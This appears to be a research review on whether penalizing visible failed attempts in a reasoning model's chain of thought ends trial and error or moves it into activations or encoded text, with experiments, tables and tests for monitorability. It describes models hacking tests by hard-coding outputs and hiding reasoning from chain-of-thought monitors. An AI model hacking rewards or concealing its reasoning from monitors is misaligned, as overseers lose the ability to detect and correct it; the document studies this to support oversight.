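# Does penalizing visible failed attempts in a model's reasoning remove trial and error or hide it?

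## What is a failed branch, and why would anyone penalize it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its chain of thought. On hard problems, much of it consists of failed attempts. The model proposes a step or solution, tests it, finds that it fails and tries something else. Computer scientists call this cycle search. A failed branch is a part of the chain of thought that works on a step or solution the model later abandons, and backtracking means dropping a failed branch and resuming from an earlier point.

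Failed branches cost money to generate and are tedious to read, so developers have reasons to train models not to write them. But the chain of thought is one of the few places where people can look for signs of what an AI system is doing and why. A model trained this way may have stopped making failed attempts, or it may still make them without writing them down.

### An example: making 24

In the 24 game, a player gets four numbers and has to combine all of them, each exactly once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division so that the result is 24. The Chinese company DeepSeek included the game among the puzzles on which it trained its reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, a chain of thought might run like this:

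> I need to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. Adding them gives 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, which is too low. Multiplying gives 8 × 3 = 24, but that leaves an 8 and a 3 over. Using those gives 8 × 3 + 8 − 3 = 29, which is too high. Swapping the signs gives 8 × 3 − 8 + 3 = 19, which is too low. Perhaps a fraction would work. 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24, so the answer is 8/(3 − 8/3).

Here is the same trace without the dead ends:

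> I need 24 from 3, 3, 8, 8. 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Answer: 8/(3 − 8/3).

Both versions are correct and give a reader enough to check the answer. The short one doesn't show how the model came up with dividing by a third. Even this small puzzle allows up to 3,888 sequences of operations (a choice of 6 pairs, then 3, then 1, with 6 ways to combine each pair), so a lucky first guess is unlikely. Someone who saw only the short version could not tell whether the model remembered the puzzle, had good intuition for fractions, or tried other candidates without showing them.

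*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which sorts the steps of reasoning traces by type, counts a check such as "Too low" as verification and only the change of course that follows it ("Try a product") as backtracking. An abandoned branch is also not always wrong. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of thought go wrong, found that models returned to branches they had left unfinished in between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the task.

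### How training fills the chain of thought with attempts

Reasoning models get their habits largely from reinforcement learning. The model writes many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer or action.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an unusually pure case, a preliminary model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. (A further reward, of equal weight, checked only the format of the output.) The algorithm then compared each output's reward *r* with those of its group:

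$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and all have the proper format. The rewards for correctness then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, within limits that keep each update small.

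The advantage applies to the whole output, so if a correct output contains three failed branches, training reinforces them along with the reasoning that solved the problem. The reward doesn't favor short solutions over long ones. So if outputs with several candidates are correct more often than outputs with only one, the model learns to try several.

DeepSeek's measurements fit this account. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily longer. The frequency of ten "reflective" words, such as "mistake", "retry" and "wrong", rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" hardly occurred early in training and spiked after step 8,000. Word counts are a crude measure of search, since a model can write "wait" and continue with the same approach. DeepSeek had skipped the usual first stage of imitating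 human solutions, partly because such solutions often leave out reflection and verification.

Outcome reward does not create search from nothing, though. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models of similar size on Countdown, a game like 24 but with a varying target number. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already verified and backtracked to some extent before training, while Llama hardly did so. Llama caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of backtracking before this training, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples with placeholder tokens in place of the reasoning did not help. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that already appear in successful attempts.

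Early in the Qwen run, the model wrote out its verdicts on candidates, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one candidate after another until one worked, without writing verdicts, even though nobody had penalized them. A reader could still follow most of the search, but the text no longer showed the model testing the candidates. Since a model can come to write out less of its search under outcome reward alone, an experiment on penalties needs an unpenalized run for comparison.

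### How failed branches come to cost reward

There is evidence that some of this text is waste. DeepSeek reports that R1 still overthinks simple questions. In *ARBOR*, models that left a branch too early usually still reached the answer, and the main effect was that they used more tokens (the words and word-pieces in which a model writes). *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that deleting failed branches from a partial chain of thought made the continuation more accurate.

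A chain-of-thought penalty reduces a model's reward during training based on the content or length of its chain of thought. It can penalize failed branches even if nobody intended it to.

One way to penalize a failed branch is process supervision, in which a grader scores the reasoning so that intermediate steps earn or lose reward as well as the answer. The grader is often a process reward model, a neural network that rates each step. Many such graders were trained on short solutions, where one mistake tends to spoil everything after it, and they are bad at judging solutions that recover from a mistake. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three open graders on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no wrong steps and one with mistakes that a later step corrected.

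| Grader | Accuracy, no mistakes | Accuracy, corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

These figures describe graders, not how a model would change if trained against them. Still, with MathShepherd as the grader, a solution that went wrong and recovered would usually count as bad.

Some methods make this assumption explicit. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) builds its grader on the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct, but acknowledges in an appendix that backtracking violates this principle. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts a whole attempt as evidence against any step that is later corrected, even when the final answer is right. That is a sensible way to label the step, but its effect on a model in training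 depends on how the developer combines the step scores. One failed branch gives the whole chain a low score if the lowest step score counts, but may have no effect if only the last step counts.

Whether a failed branch is penalized also depends on what the grader checks for. None of the failed branches in the 24 example contains a false statement (8 + 8 + 3 + 3 is 22), so a grader that checks for progress toward the answer would penalize them, but one that checks for errors would not.

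DeepSeek avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them. But for general prompts it added a safety grader that read the reasoning as well as the answer, and it also rewarded keeping the reasoning in a single language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced coding performance in a test on a smaller model, which the company accepted for readability. Developers can also expose reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

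A length penalty is blunter because it depends only on the number of tokens or words. Failed branches make up about two thirds of the words and symbols in the longer 24 trace, so the obvious way to shorten it is to leave them out, provided the right answer still appears. A length penalty might also cause a model to shortcut important reasoning steps, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

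Developers can also fine-tune a model on cleaned solutions, training it to reproduce them. This isn't strictly a penalty, because it involves no reward, but it pushes the model's text in the same direction. *STOP* (2026), for example, has a model answer 1,000 questions, keeps the successful traces, breaks each into steps, arranges the steps as a tree, prunes the tree and trains the same model on what is left. DeepSeek's cleaning for R1 was gentler. It discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and had people and models rewrite some traces in a conversational style, but it wanted to keep the reflection and verification.

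The last source of pressure to penalize failed branches is the preferences of people who read the reasoning. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of thought overwhelming, and struggled to connect premises to conclusions where the reasoning corrected itself or branched. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports studies in which users rated R1's long, meandering traces lowest, although those traces were better for training another model. But readers' preferences are not a good guide to what helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), the format with the most votes had one of the highest rates of false alarms on correct reasoning, and the least structured format performed best overall.

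If raters see the reasoning, their preferences can influence the reward. It is doubtful that this matters much today. When Anthropic first showed users the thinking of its Claude models, it wrote that it had not applied its usual character training to the thought process, so that the model could think whatever it needed to. Newer Claude models don't show the thinking text by default, and the setting for making it visible returns a summary, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

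### Failed attempts and bad intentions

Most experiments on penalized reasoning penalize a model for writing that it intends to do something wrong, such as cheating on a programming task by exploiting a flaw in the tests, rather than for failed attempts. Models have stated such intentions openly in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the position paper, Korbak (2025) cites work by Bowen Baker at OpenAI. That work suggests that rewarding a model for satisfying a reader of its chain of thought makes the chain of thought less useful to that reader.

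This may not carry over to failed attempts. Text is load-bearing if the model uses its content to reach the answer, so that changing the text changes the answer. A sentence that announces a hack may not be load-bearing, since a model can leave it out and still hack. A failed attempt such as "8 × 3 − 8 + 3 = 19, too low" rules out a candidate and helps the model choose what to try next, so a model that drops it may lose the answer. The developer also wants to stop successful hacks, which outcome reward reinforces, but usually doesn't object to the search that produces failed attempts and only wants it to use less compute or be tidier.

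The two targets overlap when the abandoned candidate is objectionable. For example, a coding agent might note in its chain of thought that it could make the tests pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, reject this because the user needs a working function, and then write the function. A crude grader would flag the trace for mentioning the cheat, and training against that grader would remove a record of good behavior.

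### What a monitor gets from dead ends

A monitor is a person or program that reads the chain of thought to detect some property of the model's behavior, and monitorability is how well this can be done. In the coding example, a monitor can see from the failed branch that the model noticed the loophole and what reason it gave for passing it up. If that reason had been that someone might notice, the finished function would look the same, but the monitor would have cause for alarm. Without the branch, the trace would look like one from a model that never thought of the cheat.

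Dead ends also help people interpret test results. Korbak and colleagues point out that reading reasoning traces can reveal flaws in evaluations, including cases where a model has memorized the answers. A trace that goes straight to the solution of a very hard problem is a warning sign of memorization, but only if models normally hit dead ends on such problems. A model that has learned to suppress its dead ends would produce direct traces whether or not it had memorized the answer.

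All of this assumes some faithfulness, meaning that the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. The reason a model gives for rejecting a plan may not be why it rejected it. Partly for this reason, researchers have turned to measuring monitorability more directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The cleaned 24 trace would plausibly score well on both, even though it has lost every failed branch.

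### Why the reasoning is readable, and what could end that

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect readable reasoning. The first is necessity. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward within the stack. A result that emerges in a high layer can get back to the low layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. This argument shows only that the information is in the text. The further claim that people can read it rests on models' strong habit of using ordinary language, which they acquire from their initial training on human writing.

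The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Korbak adds that models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought even when instructed to. The position paper calls monitoring that relies on this tendency "not generally robust" and leaves open how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters a lot for failed branches. A model may not need to write anything to test three sums on four small numbers, in which case a penalty only has to break a habit. But if the model needs to write to keep track of what it has ruled out, a penalty should lead to fewer correct answers unless the model finds another way to store that information.

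The paper lists four developments that could end the present state of affairs:

- Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the chain of thought drift away from legible English, since nothing in the reward calls for legibility.
- Developers could supervise the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter, to keep its steps valid, to give it a certain style or to rid it of offensive content.
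- Pressure could reach it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please can change the reasoning, and raters who see the reasoning may pass on their preferences.
- New architectures could do their reasoning in hidden states. A latent reasoning model passes such states, rather than words, from one reasoning step to the next.

Graders and length penalties that penalize failed branches are direct supervision, while raters' taste is a form of indirect pressure. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that process supervision might make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment. They also decline to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because visibility creates pressure to make it "look safe". A year later, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought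 Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leaks of reasoning into the grading among the concerns, and adds badly specified rewards as a separate cause of reduced monitorability.

### The question

Suppose we train two copies of a model on the same outcome reward but also penalize one copy for failed branches, and the penalized copy then writes fewer of them. It may be trying fewer candidates and failing on problems that need more. Its first guesses may have improved, so that it has less to try. It may be searching in its activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces each word, without writing any of the search down, which is called internalized reasoning. Or it may still be searching in the text, but in a form that the monitor does not recognize, which is called encoded reasoning. Relocation means that the search continues in either of these hidden ways after the penalty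 has removed its visible form.

When failed attempts disappear from a model's visible reasoning, the trial and error may have stopped, become unnecessary, or moved elsewhere. The question is how much of each has happened, and how that depends on the kind of penalty and the difficulty of the task. Reading the trace can't answer this, because all three can produce a trace with no failed attempts.

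## How much of the work do visible failed branches do?

If a model would reach the same answers without its failed branches, it has no need to do that work elsewhere when a penalty removes them, and the only loss is to people who wanted to read them. Researchers have tested whether failed branches contribute to a model's answers by training models with and without them, and by interfering with backtracking in models that already do it.

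### Training with and without the mistakes

Before today's reasoning models existed, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Stream of Search (SoS)* whether a model learns more from messy search or from clean solutions. They used the number game Countdown, with four input numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They had twelve simple search programs attempt 500,000 problems and recorded each program's steps as text, including dead ends and backtracking. The programs solved only 57% of the problems, so about 43% of the texts never reached an answer.

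One model with 250 million parameters was trained from scratch on these texts. Another model of the same size was trained on clean solutions, which contained only the steps leading to the target. Both were trained for the same number of training steps, but the second model's data included many more correct solutions (500,000 against 285,000). On problems with new input numbers, the model trained on search solved 51.27% and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%.

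Part of this big difference may have little to do with what the models learned. The search model could write up to 4,096 tokens of candidate solutions, and its answer counted as correct if a right solution appeared anywhere in the text. The other model wrote only one short solution. A fair comparison would let that model try several times too.

Even the search model did not write out its whole search. Gandhi and colleagues left out the programs' estimates of how promising each candidate looked, so the model had to make those judgments in its activations. After they trained it further with a reward for correct and efficient solutions, its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points and it examined fewer candidates before finding a solution. It needed less trial and error because it was choosing better candidates.

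### The same comparison at equal cost

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and on hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, which start with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game, a backtracking model learned from complete records of depth-first search, a procedure that follows one line until it fails, returns to an earlier choice and tries the next option. A direct-solution model learned from the same records with the failed branches cut out, and the researchers gave this model extra attempts.

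At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace, while the direct-solution model wrote many independent solutions and got credit if any of them was right. The researchers gave both models equal compute. Matching compute favors short attempts, because each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so one long trace takes more compute than several short ones with the same total length.

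The direct-solution model outperformed the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but did worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this difference to search depth. A Countdown solution takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. A model that starts afresh each time has to get every cell right in one attempt, but a model that backtracks can keep the part that works.

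They tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. When they chained two Countdown problems, the direct-solution model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at a smaller size were unclear.

The direct-solution model on Countdown still uses trial and error, but its failed attempts are in separate outputs, and an outside program checks them and discards the failures. When the researchers took the model's most frequent solution instead of using the checker, accuracy fell to about the level of a single attempt. So failed attempts don't have to be in the same trace as the answer, provided something else can identify a correct answer.

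The paper identifies two ways training on backtracking can hurt. One is that the model copies a mediocre search procedure. On Countdown, the backtracking model failed on many of the same problems as the depth-first search it had learned from, and larger versions did no better. The direct-solution model usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the problems it solved. The backtracking model improved when trained on a mixture of 32 search strategies, but it still did not beat the direct-solution model.

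The other problem, verbosity, matters more here. The researchers suspected that the model could do part of the search without writing it down, so they trained a version on records that left out the last step of each line of search. At that step two numbers are left, so there are only six possible results to compare with the target. This version solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, but it missed 19 that the original had solved.

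Shorter traces also leave room for more candidates within 4,096 tokens, so this gain doesn't isolate the value of the unwritten step. Still, the model searched about as well or better when it had to do a small part of the search in its activations. The researchers taught it the shorter form by example, not by penalizing the longer one. But the result shows that visible search can shrink without a matching loss of search, at least by one step in a small arithmetic game.

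Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with outcome reward, using the same kind of group comparison as DeepSeek. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With its longest traces, it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, while the original search program had solved 57% of the training problems. The model's mistakes also became less like the program's, so it was no longer just imitating the program.

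The direct-solution model changed differently. It now solved 82 of the 200 problems on its first attempt. It could already solve all 82 before this training, but sometimes only once in up to 64 attempts. Training also made its attempts so similar that making more of them no longer helped much. This is a fairly clean example of failed attempts becoming unnecessary at test time because the model had already made them during training.

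### Training models to recover

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) used failed branches to teach models directly how to recover. They started from pretrained Qwen models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. A program checked every step the model proposed. When a branch failed, the system turned it into a training example whose correct next move was to return to the point where the branch had left a good path.

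When the model backtracked, the system replaced the failed branch in the model's context with a short note. The note listed the branch's first step, the step where it failed and the reason for the failure. The comparison model learned only from correct solutions.

| Task | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained with failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
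| 4×4 Sudoku, expert | 48% | 66% |
| 4×4 Sudoku with written explanations, mixed difficulty | 31% | 58% |
| 4×4 Sudoku with written explanations, expert | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The abstract gives a smaller gain for Blocksworld, 13 percentage points, than the 21 points in the paper's results.

The hidden graph task explains the largest gain. The model has to find a path through a network, but it sees only the exits from its current position. However capable it is, it can't work out what lies behind an exit without going there, so failed attempts are unavoidable. A coding agent that has to run a program to find out whether it works is in a similar position. In Sudoku, by contrast, all the information is available from the start, so a good enough solver needs no failed attempts.

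In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, most of the improvement from training with failed branches came from better plans in which the model never backtracked. Over three runs, the model trained this way solved 25.2% of the test tasks that the comparison model never solved, and only a little over 11% of those successes involved backtracking. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with failure, since the exploration that produced failed branches also produced additional correct steps to learn from. Backtracking mattered more on long plans. It was involved in about half of the successes on tasks needing 28 actions, though the model solved few of these.

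The researchers also compared versions of the method on Sudoku, and models did better with the notes than without them. This fits their worry that a model will repeat a mistake once the failed branch is removed. The model may therefore need only a short record of what it tried and why that didn't work. If so, a developer could cut most of the text of a failed branch and keep its useful content.

They also tried three passes over the failed branches instead of one. The models then picked better points to return to, but those trained through the full cycle of exploration usually solved fewer puzzles. Backtracking well is evidently a different skill from solving problems, so the number of backtracks in a trace is a poor measure of how much useful search it contains.

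### How much of it is redundant?

These experiments used small models and tasks that call for search. Large reasoning models also write a lot of text that looks like search on problems where they may not need it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three open 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping.

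Most of this repetition is rechecking, which isn't strictly a failed branch because the model never abandons its answer, but a penalty on words such as "wait" would apply to both. The count also leaves out everything the model tried before it first proposed an answer. It shows that models often do too much after finding an answer, but gives little evidence about whether they needed their failed attempts to find it.

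Where a model backtracks seems to matter too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) graded the severity of backtracks in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Early, isolated corrections were common in correct traces. Wrong traces more often contained serious backtracks that continued and clustered late in the trace. At a middle level of severity, the first backtrack on the 2024 problems typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. But hard problems probably cause both wrong answers and long struggles, so this pattern doesn't show that late backtracking makes answers worse.

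Stronger models may also have less use for backtracking. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), agents solved spatial puzzles one move at a time, with or without the option to backtrack. The option raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points for some weaker models and lowered it by 1.8 to 5.8 points for some stronger ones, though all of them finished more puzzles when they could backtrack.

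*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) introduced a score that estimates how much each step in a chain of thought affects the final answer. Only a small share of steps had much effect, and these were mixed in with many "decorative" steps that had almost none. The paper says its method is approximate and may miss some causal pathways. For example, a failed branch might help mainly by changing what the model tries next, and a score based on the final answer could easily miss that.

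*Backtracking is Decorative* makes the stronger claim that removing an internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halves the rate of backtracking without changing accuracy. This held for several families of models, in mathematics and elsewhere. The intervention involved no retraining, so the models could not have learned to hide their search in response. The simplest explanation is that many of the lost backtracks were unnecessary. But the remaining half may include the backtracks that matter, and average accuracy could stay the same even if the models did worse on the hardest problems.

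Cheng and colleagues found signs of such losses. They had models rate their confidence after each proposed answer, then computed the average difference between activations at high and low ratings. When they steered models toward confidence by adding this difference to their activations after an answer had appeared, the rest of the trace became about 1,300 tokens shorter on average, with little drop in accuracy.

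When the researchers steered more weakly from the beginning, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but accuracy fell on some of the harder sets. Olmo 3's accuracy on the 2026 AIME dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, then recovered to 79.2% when they left the first 5,000 tokens unsteered. Another model's AIME score fell further with this delay, and the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that the early exploration contributes more to accuracy than the later rechecking.

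Khullar and Panda take a similar middle position in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*. They find that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that traces contain more computation than a task requires.

If a penalized model backtracks half as much and scores the same, it may have just dropped redundant checks. To argue that its trial and error was hidden instead, researchers need tasks on which the unpenalized model depends on its failed branches, such as problems with deep search trees, and they need to show this dependence before they apply the penalty.

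### Does the model decide to backtrack before it writes "wait"?

In one sense, a model's decision always comes before the text, because the network computes each word before writing it. But the decision may also form several words earlier, or depend on something the text doesn't contain.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* compared two ways of predicting backtracking. It divided chains of thought into chunks, and backtracking appeared in 3% to 10% of the chunks, often several in a row. Predictions from surface features of the text scored up to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, did better both at detecting backtracking in the current chunk and at predicting that it would begin in the next.

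The best reported probe caught 47% of the cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other chunks. Because backtracking is rare, roughly half to three quarters of its flags would be false alarms. The hidden states clearly hold some advance information, but the probe is far from reliably predicting what the model will do next.

The probes' advantage also doesn't show that this information is missing from the text. Hidden states also reflect what the model has already written. If the last line contains an arithmetic error, they may encode it, but a careful reader could spot it too. A probe that beats simple surface features may just be picking up on the meaning of the text.

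In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) went beyond prediction and caused models to backtrack. They studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the base model it was made from, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the average activations from these to get a direction in activation space.

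Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. The direction did not work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, and that reasoning training taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

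It is unclear what that something is. Ward and colleagues write in a post about the work that they looked into whether it might be uncertainty but got no conclusive result. The direction was active through much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though much less than the direction did. These findings all come from one reasoning model.

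Later work makes confidence a plausible part of the explanation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, steering along the confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as steering along a direction computed from the model's own decisions to stop or continue. But the written text also mattered, since adding a sentence that confidently restated the answer made models end their reasoning soon afterward more often than steering their activations did. The researchers caution that controlling backtracking with this direction doesn't prove that models normally rely on it to the same extent.

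*Backtracking is Decorative* traces backtracking in one model to a circuit with four parts. One part evaluates whether the reasoning is on a correct path, and another produces the word that announces a change of course. The base model already has both of these. Reinforcement learning adds a gate that determines when the evaluation leads to a backtrack.

In these studies, the model writes out the candidate line of reasoning, and its activations contain something like a judgment that the line is going badly, but this does not amount to hidden search. To demonstrate hidden search in a model that reasons in text, researchers would have to find a specific candidate that the model never wrote, show that the model tested and rejected it, and show that interfering with this process changes the answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports internal reversals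 from one answer to another, but in models designed to reason in hidden states.

The studies show that a model's judgment that a branch has failed is separate from the words that announce it. A penalty on those words could therefore remove "wait, that's wrong" and leave the judgment intact. The model would still drop the bad candidate and try the next, but a monitor that looks for announcements of failure would miss the switch.

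## What could happen to the search, and which outcome does the reward favor?

When a penalized model writes fewer failed branches, any of six things may have happened. They should differ in how well the model does on hard problems, what happens when someone edits its chain of thought, and what its activations contain.

### The six outcomes

The simplest possibility is that the model didn't need the failed attempts, because it already had its answer or would have reached it without them. The penalty then removes those attempts, and accuracy stays the same on both easy and hard problems.

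Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for redundant text in the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes on each model's activations partway through its chain of thought to predict which of four options it would finally choose. They also gave the same partial text to another model and asked which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the other model could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, their accuracy then improved at about the same pace as the other model's.

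Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So there is less to cut on hard questions, like those in GPQA-Diamond. Backtracking may also be less redundant than the text around it, because it appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. But the results were inconsistent on whether the shift and the backtracking happened at the same point.

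The model may instead have learned to make better first guesses, as Qin and colleagues' direct-solution model did on Countdown. In that case, the model did its trial and error during training and now starts with candidates it used to reach late or rarely.

Ordinary outcome reward already improves a model's guesses a lot, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?*. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 12% right in one attempt before this training and 96% after it. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both versions solved all of them, so the training had made rare successes reliable. But across all the benchmarks, another version of the trained model never solved 175 questions that the original model did, while solving only 48 that the original never solved. A model that has learned to guess better should therefore have high accuracy on the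 first attempt and benefit little from further attempts, perhaps with losses on unusual problems.

The search could also continue in the model's activations. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* shows what this might look like, though it studies Huginn, a model built to reason that way. Huginn passes its hidden state through the same layers many times before it writes a word, and researchers can read off its preferred answer after each pass. On 260 multiple-choice questions, Huginn typically spread its probability over the four options at first and then favored one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another. The option it dropped was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, it favored "fish" before switching to "echinoderm".

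*The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a model could in principle represent several next steps at once during hidden search if it feeds its hidden state back in without first choosing a word. It would then never have to commit to a step and retract it, so a probe might find several candidates at the same time but no reversal.

In an ordinary transformer, a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text (first section). A model that searches in its activations should therefore do well when the search is shallow and worse as the search gets deeper.

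The search could also stay in the chain of thought in a form the penalty doesn't recognize. The change could be mild, such as leaving out "wait" before the next candidate, or strange, such as a private code in which harmless words stand for numbers. The model would still have its written working memory, so accuracy should hold up fairly well even on hard problems.

The search may also move into the model's answer or its tool calls, where a penalty on the chain of thought doesn't apply and a reader could still find the failed attempts.

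Finally, the model may search less and fail more often. Accuracy then stays the same on problems the model can solve on the first try and drops on problems that used to take it several tries.

### How to tell them apart

The table compares what each outcome predicts for the penalized model. These are expectations based on how the outcomes work, not experimental results.

| Outcome | Accuracy, easy problems | Accuracy, hard problems | Editing the chain of thought | Probes of activations |
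|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant branches disappear | Unchanged | Unchanged | Meaning matters as much as before | Same as in the unpenalized copy |
| Better first guesses | Unchanged or higher | Holds on familiar kinds of problem | Meaning matters, wording doesn't | Good candidate appears early, few or no rejected ones |
| Search in activations | Unchanged | Falls as the search gets deeper | Content of the hidden part matters little | Rejected candidates that the text never mentions |
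| Search in unrecognized text | Unchanged | Falls slightly, if at all | Rewording lowers accuracy if the text is in code | Rejected candidates, at words that don't appear to mention them |
| Search in answers or tool calls | Unchanged | Roughly unchanged | Little effect, while editing the answer or tool results matters | Rejected candidates, but later |
| Search is lost | Unchanged | Falls sharply | Meaning matters, wording doesn't | Few or no rejected candidates |

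Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, developed tests based on editing the text. They take the probability *p* that a model gives to its answer after its own chain of thought, change the chain of thought, and measure the probability *q* of the same answer again. The effect of the change is

$$\frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)}$$

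If *p* is 0.9 and the change lowers the probability to 0.2, the score is about 0.88. If the change makes no difference, the score is 0. The researchers make three changes. They delete the chain of thought, they replace it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, or they reword it and keep the meaning. (For rewording they reverse the sign, so a harmful change gives a negative score.)

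If the reasoning is healthy, deleting or replacing the text should hurt the model's performance, but rewording it should not. If the reasoning is encoded, all three changes should hurt performance, because even rewording breaks the code. If the reasoning is internalized, deleting the text should hurt performance because the model computes while it writes, but replacing or rewording the text should make little difference.

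To check this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in these ways. One version learned to write its numbers and key terms in a fixed code. Another learned to write about calendar dates while solving a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones. The scores moved as expected overall, but the signal for encoded reasoning was clearest early in fine-tuning and then tended to fade. The researchers also found it fairly hard to teach the model encoded or internalized reasoning without making it less accurate.

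A model that hid only its failed branches would be harder to catch. In the 24 game, it might test a dozen combinations in its activations and then write only "3 − 8/3 = 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24". Deleting or replacing that line might well make the answer less likely, while rewording it would not. The reasoning would pass all three tests, just as it would if the model had guessed well or had given up searching.

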